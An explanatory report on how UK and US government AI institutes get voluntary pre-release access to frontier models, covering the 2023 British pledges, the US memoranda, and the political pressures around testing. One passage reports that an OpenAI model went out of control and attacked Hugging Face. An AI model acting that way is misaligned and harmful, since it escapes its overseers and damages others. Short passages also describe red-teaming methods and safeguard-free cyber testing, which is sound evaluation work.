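# Voluntary pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for government safety institutes

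## Government AI testing bodies and why they depend on developers' consent

Voluntary pre-deployment access means that the developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model lets a government body test it before outside users can have it. Britain and the United States each set up a body for this work in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI, the UK institute), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one (the US institute) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. Neither body has a legal right to see a model, so each can test only what a developer agrees to share, when and in the form the developer accepts.

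### Models, evaluations and releases

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and few companies train them. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to US government testing in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major frontier labs were taking part, though that count leaves out Meta.

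An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a standardised set of questions. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US institute, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it is meant to measure how much a model helps users beyond what they already know, which testers call "uplift".

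Other evaluations simulate a cyberattack. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* noted that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show whether either model could get past a competent security team.

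OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off for that test. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with some or all of these removed. Checking whether the safeguards work requires the version that customers will get, which testers try to trick with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this practice, usually called red-teaming.

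Release, or deployment, is the point at which a developer lets people outside the company use a model. It often happens in stages. Staff first use the model internally, for coding or research. The developer may then give access to selected partners, some of whom have a formal status under US Executive Order 14409 of 2026. General release follows, and can be as a hosted service, where the model stays on computers the developer controls, or as open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it.

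A test that ends the week before a public launch comes too late to catch problems that arise while only the company has the model. Such problems have already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source machine-learning company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Three months later, the UK institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

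### The case for testing before release

Much of the argument rests on whether a release can be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, since the developer can switch it off. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable went offline in 2026 after the American government imposed export controls on them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. But switching a model off does not undo a break-in already carried out with it.

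The argument holds only if testers can find the danger in the time they have, somebody with the power to act does so, and delay is useful. Recent evidence casts some doubt on the last condition. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern continues, a dangerous skill that one company withholds may be available for download from another within a year, and early testing would mostly give defenders advance warning.

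Governments also hold knowledge that companies lack. An official who works on chemical weapons can judge whether a model's answer offers a real shortcut or only repeats a textbook, and some of the material the official would compare it with is classified. The American agreements provide for evaluators from across government and for testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK institute designed its harder cyber tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

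This helps only if the secret knowledge reaches the people who run the tests and they are skilled enough to use it, and neither is guaranteed. Under the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US institute leads "unclassified evaluations" and is to coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

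The remaining reason is conflict of interest. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised in 2023 that developers would not be "marking their own homework". Three years later, Business Standard found that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

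On its own, though, this argument only supports using outside testers, who could be private auditors or companies that write questions no model has seen in training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues that governments need their own unseen tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. His company builds tests commercially, but his point is sound. A government is needed in particular for its classified knowledge.

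The homework argument also depends on the government being the more independent judge. In a report published by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The US institute sets no binding standards, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be altered or buried to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute attention and money.

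### From "safety" to "security" and "super intelligence"

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which spent about four months building a team. On 2 November 2023, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The government wanted it to test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Its summary of its research now covers risks to national security and public safety, and no longer mentions bias.

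It has over 100 technical staff and offers recruits "priority access to top models". Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

The American body started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI. In August 2024 it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations" had passed for national security for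 too long. The institute's testing changed less than the government's language about it. It kept evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The institute's latest name follows from a September 2026 order telling agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Under its current mission statement, the institute tests American companies' models and also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of their technology, two roles that are in some tension. It has no permanent head. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of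 NIST has been filling in.

Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the US institute in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, matching what it received in each of the previous two years. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million by adding one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. Funding for fiscal 2027 is unsettled. NIST has asked for an extra $17 million for AI work that year, partly to expand the institute, but the government was still running in mid-November on stopgap funding that expired on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

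The UK institute has far more money and staff than its American counterpart. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer, using its higher figure for the American budget, put the British budget at almost six times the American one and the British staff at more than three times the size. Both budget ratios imply that the UK institute receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

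### What the institutes cannot do, and what "voluntary" means

Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, block or postpone a release, or impose a fine, and more money would not change that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has "no legal power to compel companies to share models". Giving it that power would take legislation. The institute does not ask for it in its October 2026 statement, where it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

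In the United States, the institute's duties are not set out in statute. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill that would write them into law, with funding of $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, the bill would mainly let the institute continue its current work with slightly more money and less risk of abolition. Developers could still refuse to give the institute access to their models before deployment.

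Governments still have some power. The Commerce Department, the US institute's parent, used export controls against Mythos and Fable, though the institute had only a marginal role in that decision. It seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results appear to have had little influence.

Access is voluntary in the narrow sense that no law obliges a developer to give it, and no legal penalty follows if the developer refuses, delays, or offers less than the testers wanted. NIST describes both its agreements and the testing itself as voluntary. Signing a memorandum of understanding changes little, because it normally creates no enforceable duty. A company might still not feel free to refuse, for several reasons.

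Reputation is one reason for developers to grant access. Companies publicly pledged access in 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the UK institute by name on the day it opened. A later refusal would look bad beside those statements.

Government business also gives developers a reason to consent. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the president and the defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. The dispute was not about testing, but any developer then negotiating with the Commerce Department could see that it might lose government business if it fell out with Washington.

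The prospect of a legal requirement may also encourage developers to consent. The American agreements of May 2026 came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Agreements of this sort surely take longer than a day to draft, so the timing shows only that a mandate was already a possibility when the companies signed. It remains one. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, after company leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to recommend a federal response.

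Developers also benefit from the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and a company would generally rather learn of these from a government tester than from an attacker.

Pressure can also lead a developer to withhold access from a tester. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get either company's next models. Access resumed after 17 days, but British law would not have prevented a longer wait. A tester is in a position of goodwill dependence when a developer can refuse, delay or narrow its access without breaking any law, as happened here.

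### Main events, June 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain early or priority access to models |
| 2 November 2023 | Britain turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute; the US AI Safety Institute starts the same month |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
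| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes the US institute's new director after four days |
| 5 May 2026 | The US institute announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | The administration stops the US institute from publishing its model assessments |
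| 25 June 2026 | The House science committee approves a bill to put the US institute into law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that one of its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports that the White House has asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute |
| October 2026 | The UK institute regains access; the US institute becomes CAISSI |
| 1 December 2026 | The UK institute reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest cyber test |

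## The British promises of 2023 and the first dispute over whether they were kept

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let a new government taskforce test their latest models before release. Sunak announced a version of this in June and a wider agreement in November. By April 2024 the press was reporting that most of the leading developers had not given this access, and close observers disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise or had never quite made one.

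### The words of June 2023

On 12 June, Sunak (2023) told a technology industry audience in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models", which the government would use for research and safety work. He said the access would help the government build better evaluations and understand what good and harm the systems could do. He gave no other terms.

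Sunak's wording makes it hard to tell what the companies had committed to. He spoke of "models" without specifying whether he meant every new model, only the most capable ones, or whichever ones a company chose to offer. "Early" might mean three months before release or the evening before. The words "or priority" meant that access need not come before release at all. A company could have met the wording by giving officials a faster account or a higher usage limit on a model already on sale. Sunak also did not say whether the taskforce would receive a copy of a model or only a connection to the company's computers, or what would happen if a company declined.

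Engadget, in *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*, found it unclear what the companies would share. A week after the speech, it was still unclear to The Next Web, in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). Other reports were more specific. Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, wrote that the developers would share "early versions of new AI models", and New Statesman (2023) reported early access to "new foundation models", meaning large general-purpose ones. This was the natural reading of Sunak's sentence, and quite possibly the one he hoped for, but he had said neither "new" nor "early versions".

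TIME reported that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but left the technical details open, so a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant after Sunak had announced it. The government first asked for model weights, which would have let officials examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and handing them to one government would invite the same demand from others.

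The government conceded the main point and dropped the request once it became clear that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface. The June speech had not specified the form of access, and the two sides settled it in private over the following weeks. Testing would take place on company machines, the companies would keep no logs of the tests, and the testers would keep classified material out of their questions.

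### What the Bletchley statement contains

Sunak made his second announcement at the close of the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" and would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". This filled one gap in the June wording, which had not specified testing before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which implies that Britain already had some. In the UK Government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), he called the agreement "historic" and said it also covered testing after release.

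Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, called this headline achievement "light on details". Sunak had not explained whether or how the new agreement differed from the June one, or whether governments would get model weights. Sunak's office did not immediately reply to Perrigo's request for comment.

The announcement was based on the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement of the session's outcomes that Britain issued as chair of the summit. It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the summit's general declaration on AI risk a day earlier but is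 not listed.

In the opening sentence, these parties "have recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, but this does not commit them to doing so. In the main part of the statement, the participants "acknowledged" a series of points that assign different work to companies and governments. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing risks. This describes testing by the company itself and does not mention giving anyone else access to a model.

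Governments take on more responsibilities. They recognise a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen, and they plan to invest in public testing capacity and share results with one another. The passage closest to Sunak's claim states that the external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". But it appears in a paragraph about governments' responsibilities and does not specify who must supply the model, or when. At the end, the participants express a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. Nothing in the statement binds a company to submit a model to any government.

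Under the statement, governments are to ensure external evaluations of models "developed within their countries". For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that means the American government. Britain could more easily apply the phrase to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although an American company owns it. The statement leaves room for British tests of American models because it preserves the right of governments to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use. It also records that the new UK institute would build its testing process in time for the next generation of models. This was a British plan, and no company undertook in the statement to supply what it required.

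The British government was also cautious that month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper it presented to Parliament. It wrote that companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce, dropping the word "early", and that it "will seek" the same companies' agreement to provide access to the institute replacing the taskforce. The government would have had little left to seek if the companies had just promised to let the institute test their models before release. It updated the paper in January 2024 but left the sentence about seeking agreement in the future tense.

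Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both welcomed the institute that day. Amodei said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither man offered it access to a model.

### The reports of April 2024

The arrangement seemed to be working early in 2024. On 5 February the institute's chair wrote in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies", but he did not name the models or the companies. Anthropic released Claude 3 the following month.

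Then in April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, repeated the report in its newsletter and added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the center described as the most powerful publicly available language model at the time, without first giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

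Clark did not deny that his company had agreed to something, and he did not object to the principle. Meta's spokesperson did object, arguing that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American rules. Other people at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases. Secrecy terms and a fixed testing period might address those worries, but they would not address Meta's objection to complying with another country's rules.

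The newsletter treated the story as "a strong signal" that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and it called for legal requirements instead. Readers of the newsletter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the premise. One had found no good source for the commitment and suspected that a rumour had been exaggerated as it spread. Another thought it very likely that the companies had made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but conceded that nobody could accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. A further reply suggested that the agreement was only the Bletchley session on safety testing. The newsletter then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

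Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models, because it understood that the companies had voluntarily agreed to provide this access at the summit. The committee said that this, if true, would undermine the institute's mission, and it wanted the government to confirm which models the institute had tested. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, it also asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access contrary to the summit agreement.

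### A broken promise or an inflated announcement

The case that companies broke a promise is strongest against OpenAI and Anthropic, because Sunak named both in June and said they had "committed". He did not name Meta then, so the only promise Meta could have broken is the one he announced at Bletchley.

The June wording leaves it unclear whether even Anthropic broke its promise. Releasing Claude 3 untested would breach it only if "models" meant all of the company's leading models and "access" meant access before release. In November Sunak said that Britain already had privileged access, so the companies may well have been providing some form of "priority access".

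TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting supports the opposite conclusion. If the three chief executives did agree in person to access before release, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than the public wording shows, and the newsletter's complaint was fair. But TIME published its account twenty months after the meeting and did not attribute the claim of an in-person agreement to anyone. According to the same article, the government also negotiated the public wording with the companies. The resulting phrase, "early or priority", suggests that at least one side wanted flexibility.

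The November promise looks weaker still, since the chair's statement contains no promise. Over the next six months, the British side described that statement in quite different ways, giving the companies a larger part in some accounts than in others. These accounts are the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement, and two papers from the UK AI Safety Institute, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) and *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

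| Date | Source | What the companies did at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | UK Government, chair's statement | "recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers to collaborate on testing |
| November 2023 | UK Government, web page introducing the statement | "agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models" |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak, closing speech | "reached a landmark agreement" to work together on testing before release |
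| 5 February 2024 | Hogarth, third progress report | "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" |
| 9 February 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute, paper on evaluations | "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing" |
| May 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute, fourth progress report | "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations" |

Hogarth's version is the strongest of the six. Four days later his institute returned to the word "recognised", although elsewhere in the same paper it wrote that companies had agreed to work with governments on testing. The MPs seem to have relied on the stronger version. Their report shows how widely people in Westminster believed that an agreement existed, but it is not independent evidence that the companies had made one.

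All this favours the second reading, that Sunak announced more than the companies had agreed to. He had a motive, since he was hosting a summit and needed a result. But his June wording came out of a negotiation, so he did not invent the pledge, and the companies did not correct the strong version. Both facts count against attributing the whole gap to him. One reply under the newsletter argued from the companies' silence that there had been a commitment, because a company accused of breaking one it had never made would surely have said so when reporters called. That inference is reasonable but not safe, because a company arranging access with the British government had little to gain from telling the press that the prime minister had exaggerated.

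The Bletchley statement gives some support to Meta's objection, because it makes each government responsible for seeing to tests of models developed in its own country. But Meta was wrong to treat the matter as one of compliance with foreign rules, since Britain was asking for voluntary cooperation. Meta's approach would also have left its models untested by any government for the time being, because the US institute did not sign its first agreements with developers until that August. The two institutes had also just agreed to make their testing work together, which weakens the argument that a company should deal with only one of them.

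Hogarth's February announcement fits neither reading well. Taken literally, it means that several companies had given the institute models before release, so the April reports were wrong. It also means that companies were acting on what Sunak had announced, whatever the statement left out. Later evidence suggests that testing began on a smaller scale. In May, the fourth progress report described tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular, and "real engagement" from leading companies. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, which was previously unreported. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

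One completed test, on a Google model, would fit both the May report and the April press accounts. Hogarth may have used the plural to include tests still under way on unannounced models, or he may have written loosely. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the institute did not name the models. Its testing capacity was also small, with about two dozen researchers in February, and it chose models by estimated risk, using measures such as the computing power used to train them. A missing test could therefore have been the institute's own choice, but that seems unlikely for a model as capable as Claude 3, and Clark did not offer it as the explanation.

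On this evidence, Google DeepMind at least once did roughly what Sunak had described. OpenAI and Anthropic had probably led the government to expect the same but had not delivered it by April 2024. No published text contained a commitment specific enough for any of these three companies, or Meta, to have broken it.

Anthropic's next release suggests that Clark meant what he said about difficulty. On 21 June 2024 the company launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the UK institute had tested it beforehand, which Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, described as a rare move. Until then, as Hersey understood it, the institute had received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI later gave the institute access to its o1 model. Neither Hersey nor TIME names a Meta model among those the institute tested before release.

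## The written agreements between institutes and developers

The British public knew of the companies' undertakings mainly through a prime minister's statements, while the American institute got its terms in writing. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two. None of the American texts appears to be public, so outsiders know the terms only from announcements. Britain has published three memoranda in full. They deal mostly with public services, science and investment, and none includes a promise of access to a model before release.

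### The American memoranda of August 2024

According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The memoranda were firmer than Sunak's wording of June 2023 because they specified access before release, and firmer than the Bletchley statement because each company had signed its own agreement.

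NIST did not define "major" or explain who decides which models qualify. A company's new flagship would surely count, but a smaller version of it or an upgrade to an existing model might not. Like Sunak's "early", the wording sets no minimum period for access before release. Because internal use is not public release, the institute might first see a model long after the company's engineers had begun to rely on it. A framework for receiving access is also slightly weaker than a commitment to give it, since it could be just an agreed procedure for receiving whatever a company chooses to offer.

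The companies described the deal differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", as SC Magazine reported, without limiting it to major models. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had said that spring that such testing was very difficult to implement, described it as testing "before widespread deployment" in a statement to FedScoop for *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, a phrase that would allow a limited launch first. It would be a mistake to read much into the wording, since it comes from a social media post and an emailed comment rather than a contract.

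The memoranda also provide for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. FedScoop judged that the agreements went deeper than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration.

NIST added that the institute planned to work closely with the UK institute and give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST described this as a plan, so it may not be a term of the memoranda. The two institutes had a separate memorandum with each other, and the UK institute had already shared its results from testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) later credited joint research by the two institutes with security improvements at both companies, which had published their own accounts of the changes. The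 companies made those changes by choice, because the announced terms do not oblige them to act on feedback.

### What a memorandum leaves to the developer

A contract creates duties that a court will enforce. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and neither can sue if the other changes its mind. Whatever the document is called, a court would ask whether the parties meant to be bound. Careful drafters therefore state expressly that it is not binding, and all three British memoranda include such a statement. Outsiders cannot check whether the American ones do, but NIST calls its agreements voluntary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that violating SB 1047, a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's signature, would bring penalties, while departing from a voluntary memorandum would not.

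The developer sets the launch date, and nothing in the announced terms obliges it to wait for the institute's results. It also chooses which version to provide. An early copy saved partway through training, the finished model with its safeguards on, and a copy with the safeguards removed would all count as access.

The 2024 announcement does not cover who may publish results or whether a company can object to a draft. Later events suggest that the memoranda do not require publication. The institute has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If the institute and the companies had promised each other that results would be public, someone would probably have cited that promise by now.

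NIST announced no notice period or exit procedure. A company could presumably end the arrangement by letter, or leave the memorandum in place and not offer its next model.

The agreements may include binding confidentiality clauses even if their other terms are not binding. Such clauses are common in otherwise non-binding memoranda, and a company sharing an unreleased model has an obvious reason to insist on one. But neither NIST nor the companies described such a clause when they announced the agreements, so this is a guess.

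The American memoranda have lasted, although probably nobody can enforce them. The institute signed them under President Biden, and NIST presented them as building on his executive order. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept both partnerships. Having written agreements probably helped, because new officials inherited a working arrangement instead of having to negotiate access from scratch. But the companies also had their own reasons to continue, so the memoranda may have contributed little.

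### The agreements of May 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration pledged to work with technology companies to vet their models for national security risks. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced its next round of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described these agreements as fulfilling the pledge, at a time when officials were growing alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

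The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and carry out related research. NIST described the testing in more detail than it had in 2024. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the institute convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which could remove a limit that British testers accepted in 2023, when they agreed to keep classified material out of their questions.

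Most of this describes practice or grants permission. NIST said that developers often supply a reduced-safeguard model, not that the agreements require them to. It added that the drafters had allowed for the flexibility needed to respond to advances in AI. That flexibility is useful because a test can be out of date within a year, but it also suggests that the agreements contain few specific terms that a tester could hold a company to.

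The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by the day it announced the new agreements, so it must have done them under the two older memoranda, under a separate arrangement, or on publicly available models. Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report, noted that the authorities had not disclosed which models they had tested. The total therefore gives little idea of how often companies have provided models before release. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 before public release.

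It is also hard to establish how the terms changed for OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were ongoing and reflected "updated MOUs", so there seem to be new texts. According to Mediafax, the authorities did not specify what the parties had changed.

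NIST's 2024 announcement was about safety research, while its 2026 announcement is about national security, with the stated aims including keeping the government informed about "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" where the earlier one described joint research on reducing risks. It also no longer describes the models covered as "major" or mentions the UK institute.

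The press releases come from two administrations with different preferences, however, and the working terms of the agreements could be much the same. Developers may have been supplying models with reduced safeguards since 2024. The missing reference to Britain most needs explaining, because four months later the White House asked developers to keep new models from the UK institute. The public cannot tell whether the updated memoranda still provided for any joint work.

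Microsoft is the only new signatory to have described its agreement at length. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it commits to working with NIST on better methods for adversarial assessment, which tests for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. The two will develop shared datasets and procedures, and build on Microsoft's own tools for detecting tampering with models. Microsoft mentions testing its frontier models, but only NIST's announcement specifies that this will happen before release. Judging by Microsoft's account, the agreement is as much about improving tests as about submitting to them.

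Anthropic's updated terms came during its dispute with the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware reported that two lawsuits were unresolved and that a federal judge had called the supply chain designation "Orwellian". The company evidently kept its arrangement with one department while in open conflict with another.

NIST also described the institute as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, which is convenient for companies that might otherwise deal with several agencies. That role may not stay in the Commerce Department. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with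 the Commerce Department.

By the same account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. If so, White House officials may already have been helping to run it when it announced the May agreements. The account relies on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented. The voluntary terms give the companies some protection, since a developer that distrusts the new management can stop sharing models.

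### Developers without an American agreement

Meta is the largest American developer missing from the announcements. In 2024 its spokesperson objected to British testing, arguing that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. In June 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) and *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that the American government was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. There was hope of a signature soon, but none appears to have been announced.

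NIST's announcements don't name any Chinese developer either, or Amazon, Inflection and Mistral, which were all on the Bletchley list. The institute has still published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, as Axios noted. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so testers need its consent only to see a model before its release or to get unpublished information about it.

### The British memoranda of 2025

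The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK institute's parent, agreed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

Only one clause of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the institute. In it, the department and the company agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks. The rest covers using AI to help citizens find government information and services online, as well as science, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use AI at work. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the deal alongside the institute's shift in focus to security that month. In its announcement, Anthropic described continuing work with the institute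 to "research and evaluate" capabilities but did not mention unreleased models.

The institute appears in the last section of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which mostly describes what the parties may do. They may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute to include a new programme for sharing technical information, and they may explore joint safety research. Earlier sections deal with the use of AI in justice, defence and education, and with OpenAI's possible role in AI Growth Zones, the areas Britain has chosen for new data centres. OpenAI (2025) accurately summarised the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

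Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The access clause is the only one in the three British texts that covers testers' access to models. Like Sunak's phrase "early or priority", it does not specify that access must come before release.

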